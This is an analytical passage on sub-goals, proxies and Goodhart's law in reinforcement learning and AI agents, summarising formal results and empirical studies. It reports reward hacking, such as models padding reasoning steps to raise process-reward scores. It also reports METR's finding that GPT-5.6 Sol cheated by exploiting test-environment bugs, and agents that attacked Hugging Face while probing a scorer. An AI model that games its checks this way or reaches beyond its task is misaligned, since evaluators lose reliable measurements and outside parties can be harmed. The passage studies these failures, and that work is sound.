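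With a small change to the example, the robot never reaches the goal. The robot can now also move back to the left, and the right-hand sub-task ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which Dietterich calls a very natural definition. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, completing each sub-task by the shortest route. The fix is to count the right-hand sub-task as successful only when the robot reaches the goal. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex domains.

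### Success rates chosen to fit together

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) derive the requirements for each sub-task from those of the whole task. In their running example, an agent must have at least a 0.95 probability of crossing a labyrinth without touching lava. A separate learner handles each room. From every entry condition in which it may start, it must reach one of its exit conditions within a time limit, with at least some minimum probability.

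The method runs as follows:

1. Build a small model of the task in which each action means "run this learner" and leads either to the next room or to failure.
2. Use the model to find a route and a minimum probability for each learner on it, such that the whole task reaches the required probability.
3. Train a learner and estimate from trial runs how often it succeeds.
4. If it falls short, put the estimate into the model and go back to step 2. Stop when the whole system meets its specification or the training budget runs out.

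On a route through five rooms, each learner could aim for about 0.99, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. If one room is difficult and its learner reaches only 0.96, the other four need about 0.9974 each. If that learner reaches only 0.94, the route can't reach 0.95 however well the others do, so the system has to avoid that room. In experiments, the system planned routes that avoided difficult sub-tasks and didn't train learners it didn't need.

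Neary and colleagues prove that if every learner meets its specification, some way of combining them meets the specification for the whole task. Unlike the rates for obstacles, the learners' minimum success rates can be multiplied without assuming independent failures, because each minimum applies from every entry condition, whatever happened in earlier rooms. An average success rate wouldn't be enough. Suppose a learner always succeeds from nine entry points and succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the tenth. Its average is 98 per cent, but if the previous learner always stops at the tenth point, it succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. The first version of the work, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), therefore judges each learner by its worst entry condition. It allows any training method and any reward, as long as the trained learner passes this test.

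The proof depends on assumptions that correspond closely to the five premises. The learners have to be "composable", meaning that the exit conditions of one either all lie within the entry conditions of another or don't overlap with them at all. Otherwise, a learner could finish its room correctly but in a place where the next one can't start. Neary and colleagues also assume that some mechanism correctly detects when a learner has reached an exit. And the environment has to behave as it did when they measured the success rates.

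Those measurements limit what the theorem can guarantee in practice. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a learner succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time from one entry point, a designer needs about 300 trial runs without a single failure. She can't test every entry point where positions vary continuously, so although the theorem is exact, she has to apply it to estimates.

The 2023 version extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings, including some that use camera images of what is in front of them. It also reuses trained learners in new tasks. In one case, before taking any steps in a new environment, the system correctly predicted that a plan would meet its specification there.

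The remaining 5 per cent risk differs from the failures in Dietterich's two rooms. In the labyrinth, the exit of the last room is the goal, so an agent that completes every sub-task on its route completes the task. The risk is that a sub-task fails, and the agent can report that.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

The same questions apply to language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step, so the learner gets feedback on a long solution before it reaches the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that supervising steps can be highly effective in mathematics, but warns that a model may learn to write plausible but incorrect steps.

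Some of the exploits resemble the bicycle's circles. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small models with a reward of 1 for each sentence of reasoning that was faithful to the source text and −1 for each one that wasn't. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing. Each one earned a reward, as each visit to the sub-goal did in the loop. The researchers added a penalty based on comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one.

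*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models exploited two reward formulas by changing the number of steps in their solutions. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 75 per cent on its steps, and adding sixteen trivial correct steps raises that to 95 per cent without fixing the mistake. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Ten correct steps then earned 0.1 each, while a single step earned 1.0, so models put the whole solution into one step. Both formulas made the reward depend on the number of steps, which had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

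Step-level scoring can still work well. In the same study, a process reward model trained on synthetic checks produced better results on competition mathematics than rewards based on the known correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process reward models as harder to exploit than outcome rewards. That may be true when the outcome reward comes from another learned model, which a fluent wrong answer can fool. It is less plausible when a program compares the final answer with the correct one, because padding can't change the result.

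The guide also calls step rewards a direct application of Ng and colleagues' theorem, with the fraction of valid steps so far as the potential. The theorem applies only if the bonus is the change in potential and the potential returns to zero when the solution ends. Suppose one policy gets 60 per cent of answers right with half its steps valid, and another gets 40 per cent right but pads its solutions until nearly all the steps are valid. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and no discounting, the policies score about 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 if the potential keeps its final value, so training favours the worse one. If the potential drops to zero at the end, they score 0.6 and 0.4. The rewards in the faithfulness study don't have this form, because a sentence that adds nothing still earns 1, which is never subtracted later.

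Bonuses in the correct form cancel over the whole solution, so a right answer reached by invalid steps earns as much as one reached by valid steps. A designer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to include it in the main reward, where the process reward model's errors can change what the learner aims for. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that such models often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of following the logic. In a potential, this weakness would mainly slow training, but in the main reward it encourages the learner to produce those signs.

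## Sub-goals used as measures of the main goal

A proxy is a measurable quantity or check that a designer uses in place of the intended goal. One example is a process reward model that relies on surface signs of logic. A sub-goal is also a proxy for the main goal if the designer rewards or judges an agent by whether it achieves the sub-goal, and nobody has shown that this is enough to achieve the main goal.

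Satisfying a complete refinement guarantees the main goal in every history, however unusual. A proxy is only evidence that the main goal is met, and that evidence comes from ordinary behaviour, such as the mornings when a neighbour ordered the father's taxi. An agent that optimises a proxy searches for whatever scores highest, so it may find behaviour that nobody has tried before, where the proxy may no longer correlate with the main goal.

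Most goals have no check that is as good as the goal itself, but in a few fields designers do have one. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a valid proof is what the designer wants. As long as the agent can't tamper with the checker, no amount of optimising to pass it does any harm.

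The loss of correlation between a measure and a goal when the measure is optimised is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and so improve their ratings. A low acceptance rate is reasonable evidence of quality while universities admit the best people who apply, but much weaker evidence once they turn people away to lower it. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding failure is called reward hacking, where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the true reward.

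### A budget with one item missing

Suppose a designer cares about three things, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has 12 units of resources to divide among them. Her utility is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit of anything is worth less than the one before. Nobody measures *c*, so the agent's proxy is √*a* + √*b*. The agent starts with most of the resources in *c* and moves them to *a* and *b*:

| Resources (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Proxy | Utility |
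|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Until the agent reaches (4, 4, 4), every gain on the proxy is also a gain in utility, so a designer who had watched only those moves would have good reason to trust the proxy. From (4, 4, 4) to (6, 6, 0), the proxy rises from 4 to 4.90, but utility falls from 6 to 4.90. Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit out of *c*, where it is worth far more than in *a* or *b*.

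Learned rewards can produce the same curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually worsen performance as measured by a better one. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of those studies, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

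*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes watching for the turn by tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation is close to 1 while the proxy works and drifts towards 0 or below when it doesn't. It would be positive over the first four rows of the table and negative over the last four. But the designer has to measure the true reward to calculate it, at least for a sample of runs, and she probably chose a proxy because the true reward was hard to measure. The correlation also covers only what has happened so far, so at (3, 3, 6) she couldn't tell from it that the turn is one step away.

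### How much an incomplete proxy can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a proxy is costly. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The designer cares about several attributes of the world. Her utility is continuous and rises with each of them, and each has a minimum value.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can't raise all of them forever.
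- The proxy is continuous and rises with some of the attributes, but leaves out at least one.
- The agent keeps optimising the proxy until it approaches the highest value it can reach.

The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This is why *c* ends at 0 in the budget example.

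An attribute missing from the sub-goals can fall to its minimum without harming the designer. If her utility were *a* + *b* + *c*, moving all 12 units out of *c* would leave her as well off as before. In the example with square roots she does lose, but her utility can't fall below 4.90 because *c* can't fall below zero.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute tend to satisfy this condition. Second, an attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum. When the first condition holds, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is a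 minimum low enough that fully optimising the proxy reduces the designer's utility to that level or below. Without the first condition, this is not true of every incomplete proxy.

To see what the second condition does, suppose *c* can go below zero, like a bank account with an overdraft, and each unit of debt lowers the designer's utility by one. With an overdraft limit of 10, the agent borrows all 10 and reaches (11, 11, −10), where the proxy is 6.63 and utility is −3.37. With a limit of 100, it reaches (56, 56, −100), where the proxy is 14.97 and utility is about −85. The agent and the proxy function are the same in both cases, so the damage depends on how far *c* can fall.

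Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe cases where improving the proxy improves utility. If the agent must leave every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. This requirement is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the designer can change the proxy as the agent works. At (1, 1, 10), one more unit of *a* adds about 0.41 to utility, and one more unit of *c* adds about 0.15. A proxy that counts only *a* and *b* therefore covers the attributes that matter most at that point, and optimising it a little raises utility if the agent doesn't waste resources. At (4, 4, 4) the three attributes matter equally, so the designer should stop the agent or give it a new proxy. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't obstruct her. She also has to know how much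 *c* currently matters, even though the proxy leaves it out.

### Proxies that can't be hacked

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider where full optimisation ends. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test, which asks whether any improvement on the proxy could ever make things worse. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

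Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the first and second reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and any change of policy that increases the expected proxy reward will not lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Value in the proxy | Hackable? | Where the rankings disagree |
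|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

Safe and unsafe proxies are hard to tell apart at a glance. The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3. At 3, the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning those two than for cleaning the kitchen.

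The table also covers only cases where the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, the first row becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, the two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. This holds if the agent can use any randomised policy and neither reward scores all policies equally. It still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. More generally, it holds for any set of policies that leaves room for small variations in every direction.

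The argument is simplest when an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of a run to decide which policy to follow. Suppose both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst one, and each policy is scored from 0 per cent for the worst to 100 per cent for the best. If a policy scores 70 per cent on the proxy and 60 per cent on the true reward, a coin toss that picks the best policy 65 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 65 per cent on both. The policy scores higher than the coin toss on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy has the same score on both rewards, in which case they rank all policies identically.

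A main reward with potential-based bonuses for sub-goals passes this test because the bonuses leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but a reward that is merely simpler than the true one does not pass.

The result is more favorable when the agent has only finitely many policies, for instance because it must choose from a list of approved plans and can't pick among them at random. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently than the true reward does but still distinguishes between some of them. The first row of the table is an example. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this proxy is easy to measure.

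Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts two rewards as hackable even if they differ only on behaviour that is excellent but scores badly on the proxy, which an agent is unlikely to find. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise restricting which policies the agent can use or limiting how hard it optimises, and validating a policy before deploying it.

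### When over-optimisation stays mild

The harm a hackable proxy does depends partly on its largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results that treat the difference between the proxy and the goal as a random error. Optimising the proxy stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that the goal takes extreme values more often. As the error's tail gets heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and can then become harmful.

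Suppose an agent writes many plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If the plans' true quality and the errors in their scores are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the amount by which the winning score exceeds the mean reflects better quality, however many plans the agent compares. But if the scoring program has a rare bug that adds a million points, a long enough search will find a plan that triggers it, and there is no reason to expect that plan to be good. For a designer whose agent will search through many plans, the largest possible scoring error therefore matters much more than the typical one.

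*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition of hacking than Skalse and colleagues, which makes guarantees easier to obtain. It starts from a reference policy, such as the agent's present behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In the budget example, moving from (1, 1, 10) to (6, 6, 0) would be a hack by this definition, because utility falls from 5.16 to 4.90, but moving there from (0.5, 0.5, 11) would not, because utility rises from 4.73.

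*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that this kind of hacking can't happen with a proxy that its method has repaired. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the correlation can also support guarantees for policies that training keeps close to the reference policy. Such results are valuable where present performance is already good, but a guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy doesn't secure the main goal if that policy often misses it.

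### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers can directly measure the gap between a check and a goal in software, because automated tests and experienced maintainers can judge the same work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects and asked them whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code.

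The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. They didn't know who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so a maintainer's decision is a noisy measure of quality. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its solutions accepted would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models still scored on average 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

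The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Only the patches in the first group clearly failed to solve the task despite passing the tests. In the other two, the agent may have solved the problem as described but missed something else the maintainers wanted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but according to the maintainers, it also produced more patches that passed the tests and still didn't work properly. The increase in its pass rate therefore overstates its improvement at the task.

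These results show that the tests are an incomplete check. They don't show that the agents were exploiting the tests, since an agent can write a flawed patch in good faith. METR also doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and newer models may do better. Still, a high test score is weak evidence that a given patch is ready to use.

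Rubrics create the same risk for written answers. A rubric is a list of items that a grader scores one at a time, and designers can train a model on the total. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives one point each for naming the likely cause, mentioning side effects, saying when to see a doctor, and so on. A model could earn every point by listing a dozen causes, all known side effects and several reasons to see a doctor, in an answer so long that the patient can't work out what to do. Clarity corresponds to *c* in the budget, because each added sentence may earn a point but makes the answer slightly less clear. The designer can add an item for clarity, but the total will then depend on how well the grader can judge clarity.

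### When success depends on how the evaluator counts

Some agents do exploit their tests. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbade. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those runs:

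| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. They differ only in whether passing the check by cheating counts as doing the task. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The lowest estimate counts as failures only the cheating that METR detected, so undetected cheating would make it too high.

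An agent's attention can also shift from the task to the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

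### Would more checks close the gap?

Designers can reply that these checks were too few or too weak, and that an agent that passes enough good checks will have achieved the main goal. The budget example partly supports this. When the proxy covers two of three attributes, fully optimising it leaves utility 18 per cent below the best possible value. When the proxy covers nine of ten attributes, with the same budget of 12 units, the loss is only 5 per cent.

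That reassurance depends on the missing attribute having a safe minimum. If the tenth attribute has an overdraft limit of 100, as *c* did earlier, full optimisation brings utility to about −68, when 10.95 was possible. With two attributes out of three covered, it was −85. Going from two checks to nine hardly helps, because nearly all the loss comes from the attribute left unchecked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies whether the proxy leaves out one attribute or a hundred. Limiting what the agent may do to unlisted attributes would help more than adding a tenth of the missing checks.

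Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw on learning theory to replace the single proxy with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of error, set of situations and acceptable threshold. In their driving example, one model imitates human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads, and another responds much better to rare hazards. The first model can have a lower average error over ordinary driving even though it is far more dangerous. With separate thresholds, extra precision on wide roads doesn't count once the model has met that requirement, so it can't make up for hitting an obstacle.

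They then ask whether success on some requirements carries over to others. For a finished model, their answer is a test that a designer could actually run:

1. Fix the model.
2. Draw requirements at random from the whole collection, independently of how anyone trained the model.
3. For each one, measure the model's average error in a number of fresh situations.
4. Accept the model only if it meets every threshold.

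Suppose the designer wants to reject any model that misses more than 5 per cent of the requirements by a margin of more than 0.1, on a scale where errors run from 0 to 1. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formulas, she needs 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 trials. Such a model would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. To lower the tolerated share of missed requirements to 1 per cent, she needs 600 requirements and 21,000 trials.

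This is progress on the reply, because the result doesn't depend on the kind of model or how it learned. But the result has limits that matter for a guarantee about the main goal.

A model can pass the test while failing some requirements. If the main goal needs all of 1,000 requirements, a model that badly misses 1 per cent of them fails ten, and so fails the main goal. The model can also miss any number of requirements by less than the margin. An AND-refinement requires every sub-goal to hold, so a certificate that most of them hold can't replace a proof or a check that they all do. Such a certificate suits a main goal that an agent can satisfy to a degree.

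If the designer uses the test results to improve the model or to choose among several models, she also needs new requirements for the next test, or an analysis that allows for the selection. Otherwise, the old requirements become targets, and passing them is weaker evidence than before. A team that fixes its agent after each failed check and reruns the same checks can reach a perfect score while learning very little about whether the agent meets the main goal.

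Training is harder to analyse than testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements that the previous model met badly. If some single model could meet all the requirements by a margin, and if the training procedure is good enough at every round, the resulting collection of models meets every training requirement with high probability. However, each task is handled by a model picked at random from the collection, and the guarantee covers the average over those picks, so a particular model may still fail a requirement. The theorem also doesn't cover requirements outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements extends to unseen ones, and they report no experiments.

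Finally, the certificate covers only the collection from which the designer draws. If all 1,000 of her requirements concern *a* and *b*, a model can pass any random sample of them while driving *c* to its minimum. Near-duplicate requirements raise the count without covering anything new. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. They add that the agent writing the requirements and the model learning from them may share blind spots, in which case both would overlook *c*.

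## Stated goals that omit part of what the designer wants

An attribute like *c* can also go unmeasured because the designer never wrote it down. Proofs, monitors and automatic checks that compare the agent's work only with the stated goal can't detect this omission. It puts at risk the premise of adequacy, which is the step from the stated goal S to the intended goal I. A proof of adequacy would need I as a formula, but once the designer has written I down, it becomes part of S, and she again has to ask whether S includes everything she wants. Evidence for adequacy therefore has to come from outside the specification, for instance from the people who will use the result or the records of the system that the agent is changing.

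### A retry that charges customers twice

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a checkout that keeps timing out. The user tells an agent to "add a retry module to pay again", but the request logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the response was lost. The agent adds the retry as told, and customers pay twice.

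This invented case isolates adequacy well. If the agent writes the module, connects it to the checkout and tests it on simulated time-outs, these sub-goals can entail the stated goal and be consistent with each other, and the agent can report them truthfully. The agent that paid Alex twice decided to pay again, whereas here the user asked for it.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

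- True requirements are the conditions that the finished work has to meet. The project fixes them before the agent starts, and the user may not know them all.
- Stated requirements are what the user asks for, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding.
- Inferred requirements are the agent's working estimate of the true ones, which it can revise as it reads files, runs experiments or receives messages.

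If *r*ᵢ is 1 when the work meets requirement *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the outcome is the product *r*₁ × ... × *r*ₙ, so a single unmet requirement makes it 0. These terms fit the levels from intended goal to report as follows:

| Level | Payment example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Every order goes through with exactly one charge | True requirements |
| Stated goal | "Add a retry module to pay again" | Stated requirements |
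| Between stated goal and sub-goals | What the agent takes the user to need | Inferred requirements |
| Sub-goals | Write, connect and test the module | |
| Report | "The retry works" | |

The stated main goal does not fully match what the designer wants. An agent can learn from a project's records that customers should pay only once, but it can't learn that a woman wants her father to bring his scans unless something like a letter from the clinic mentions them.

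Stated requirements can be wrong as well as incomplete. In one of the study's tasks, the user suggests splitting database commands at every comma, although some quoted values contain commas. An agent that does exactly this would split those values too, satisfying the stated goal but not the intended one.

### Why omissions are normal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that omissions from stated goals are routine and largely unavoidable, so they are not necessarily the fault of a careless user. They compare an AI system's reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every state of the world, and economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't say what happens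 if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Most of the reasons also apply to AI. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and writing a rule for each one they do think of may take more effort than it seems worth. They can't always express what they want in terms a court could verify or a learning algorithm could use. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. The user with the checkout could also correct the instruction later, but only after customers had paid twice. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models and also concludes that complete contracts aren't feasible.

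Contracts between people work in spite of their gaps because they contain implied terms. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms will walk around it, because she expects others to blame her or make her pay for the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions. They don't suggest building in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless the injured people hold it sacred.

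A language model trained on human writing can often supply such a term, which a robot with only a reward function can't. But the model doesn't face the penalties a worker would for ignoring the term, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties seem hard to apply to machines.

### How much agents miss when the instruction is incomplete

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, to measure how well agents identify and meet requirements that the user leaves out. Each task has five true requirements, fixed in advance, that a program can check. The user's first instruction covers none of the five in 39 per cent of the tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent. The agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments.

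In one task, a manager wants a nightly check that compares a company's services with their declared settings. He says that a change in the order of the settings doesn't count as a difference, but he leaves out two requirements that are evident from recordings of earlier runs. A problem that returns after it has cleared needs a new record, and deleting a declaration must also delete its records.

The agents worked under three conditions:

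- Literal: the prompt tells the agent to treat the incomplete instruction as the whole specification and infer nothing beyond it.
- Partial: the agent gets the same instruction, but the prompt tells it to treat the user's messages as evidence of what the project needs.
- Full: the agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, with an instruction that states all five requirements.

In the literal and partial conditions, an agent could submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, a language model playing the user learned of one consequence, such as a double charge, and wrote a new message. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the work met all five requirements:

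| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
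| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

The success rate at the first submission was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with full ones. The average share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. Kimi-K3, for example, met 69 per cent of the requirements but met all five in only 22 per cent of the tasks. Four smaller models did badly even with full instructions, so their results are of little use for judging the effect of omitting requirements.

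The literal condition comes closest to testing whether satisfying the stated goal gives the designer what they want, and the success rate there was at most 19 per cent. This condition is an artificial control, because the agent may not fix anything that nobody asked it to fix. Agents prompted to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first submission. In the full condition, the stated goal was adequate, so failures there occurred because the agent did not achieve it.

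Omissions did more damage in the research tasks than in the software tasks, where the agent often discovers an unmet requirement by running the program. In research, the requirement may concern a suitable range or control, and the agent has to read the records to notice that it is unmet.

### Feedback, planning and the kinds of failure

Feedback helped, but even after four submissions, each model's success rate was 16 to 47 percentage points lower than with full instructions and one submission. After the first submission, the eight models met 37 to 59 per cent of the requirements the user had just complained about in their next attempt. They met at most 18 per cent of the remaining unstated requirements before the user complained about them.

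Across these models, 40 per cent of the reported requirements were still unmet two submissions later, although the same models met 84 per cent of those when the full instruction stated them. This is probably because users report a consequence of breaking a rule, whereas the specification states the rule itself. In one task, the user complained that a connection stayed open after a data stream ended. The rule also covered streams that failed or that a program abandoned halfway. An agent can fix and test the reported case and still break the rule in the other two.

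Liu and colleagues also tried a plan mode on three models, in which the agent investigated the project without editing anything, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. Plan mode didn't raise the success rate for any of the three. For Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of requirements met fell by 13.5 and 11.3 points. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then faithfully carried out an incomplete plan. This was one simple design, so other kinds of planning may do better.

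An audit of 100 failed runs in the partial condition, covering all twelve models, found these main causes:

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a rule of its own instead of the one the project documents | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but it didn't fix it | 21 |
| It fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| It acted on the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
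| It never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| It broke a requirement that it had already met | 4 |
| It broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The first five rows cover 72 runs in which the agent mishandled available evidence. Smaller models account for 14 of the 24 breakdowns.

The size of these losses depends heavily on how the researchers designed the tasks. Language models built the tasks from fully specified ones, though human experts reviewed and repaired them. A language model also played the user, and it couldn't reproduce everything real users do, such as revealing requirements gradually. Every first instruction left out at least three of the five requirements, and the researchers made sure the project revealed every omitted one, which real projects may not do. The figure of 53 to 67 points therefore isn't an estimate of how often ordinary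 instructions lead to failure.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen conversations between real users and coding agents, averaging 17 user messages each. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 46 and 66 per cent.

Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later in those 56 conversations. The other 48 per cent seem to have needed input from the user. The annotators counted evidence that appeared during the work, such as errors, so the agent couldn't have inferred all of the 52 per cent at the start. They also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was.

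### Missing outcomes and missing limits

Some omitted requirements are results that the designer wants, and others are limits on how the agent may achieve them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, gives an example of a missing result. A tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects it to pass through the city centre, which they also want to see. The agent sends them by metro, so they reach the museum without seeing the centre. The vase is an example of a missing limit.

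One way to tell the two kinds of requirement apart is to imagine that the agent does nothing. The vase stays safe, but the tourist doesn't see the city centre. The payment example involves both kinds. Each order needs at least one charge, which is the outcome the user had in mind, and at most one, which is the limit the instruction left out.

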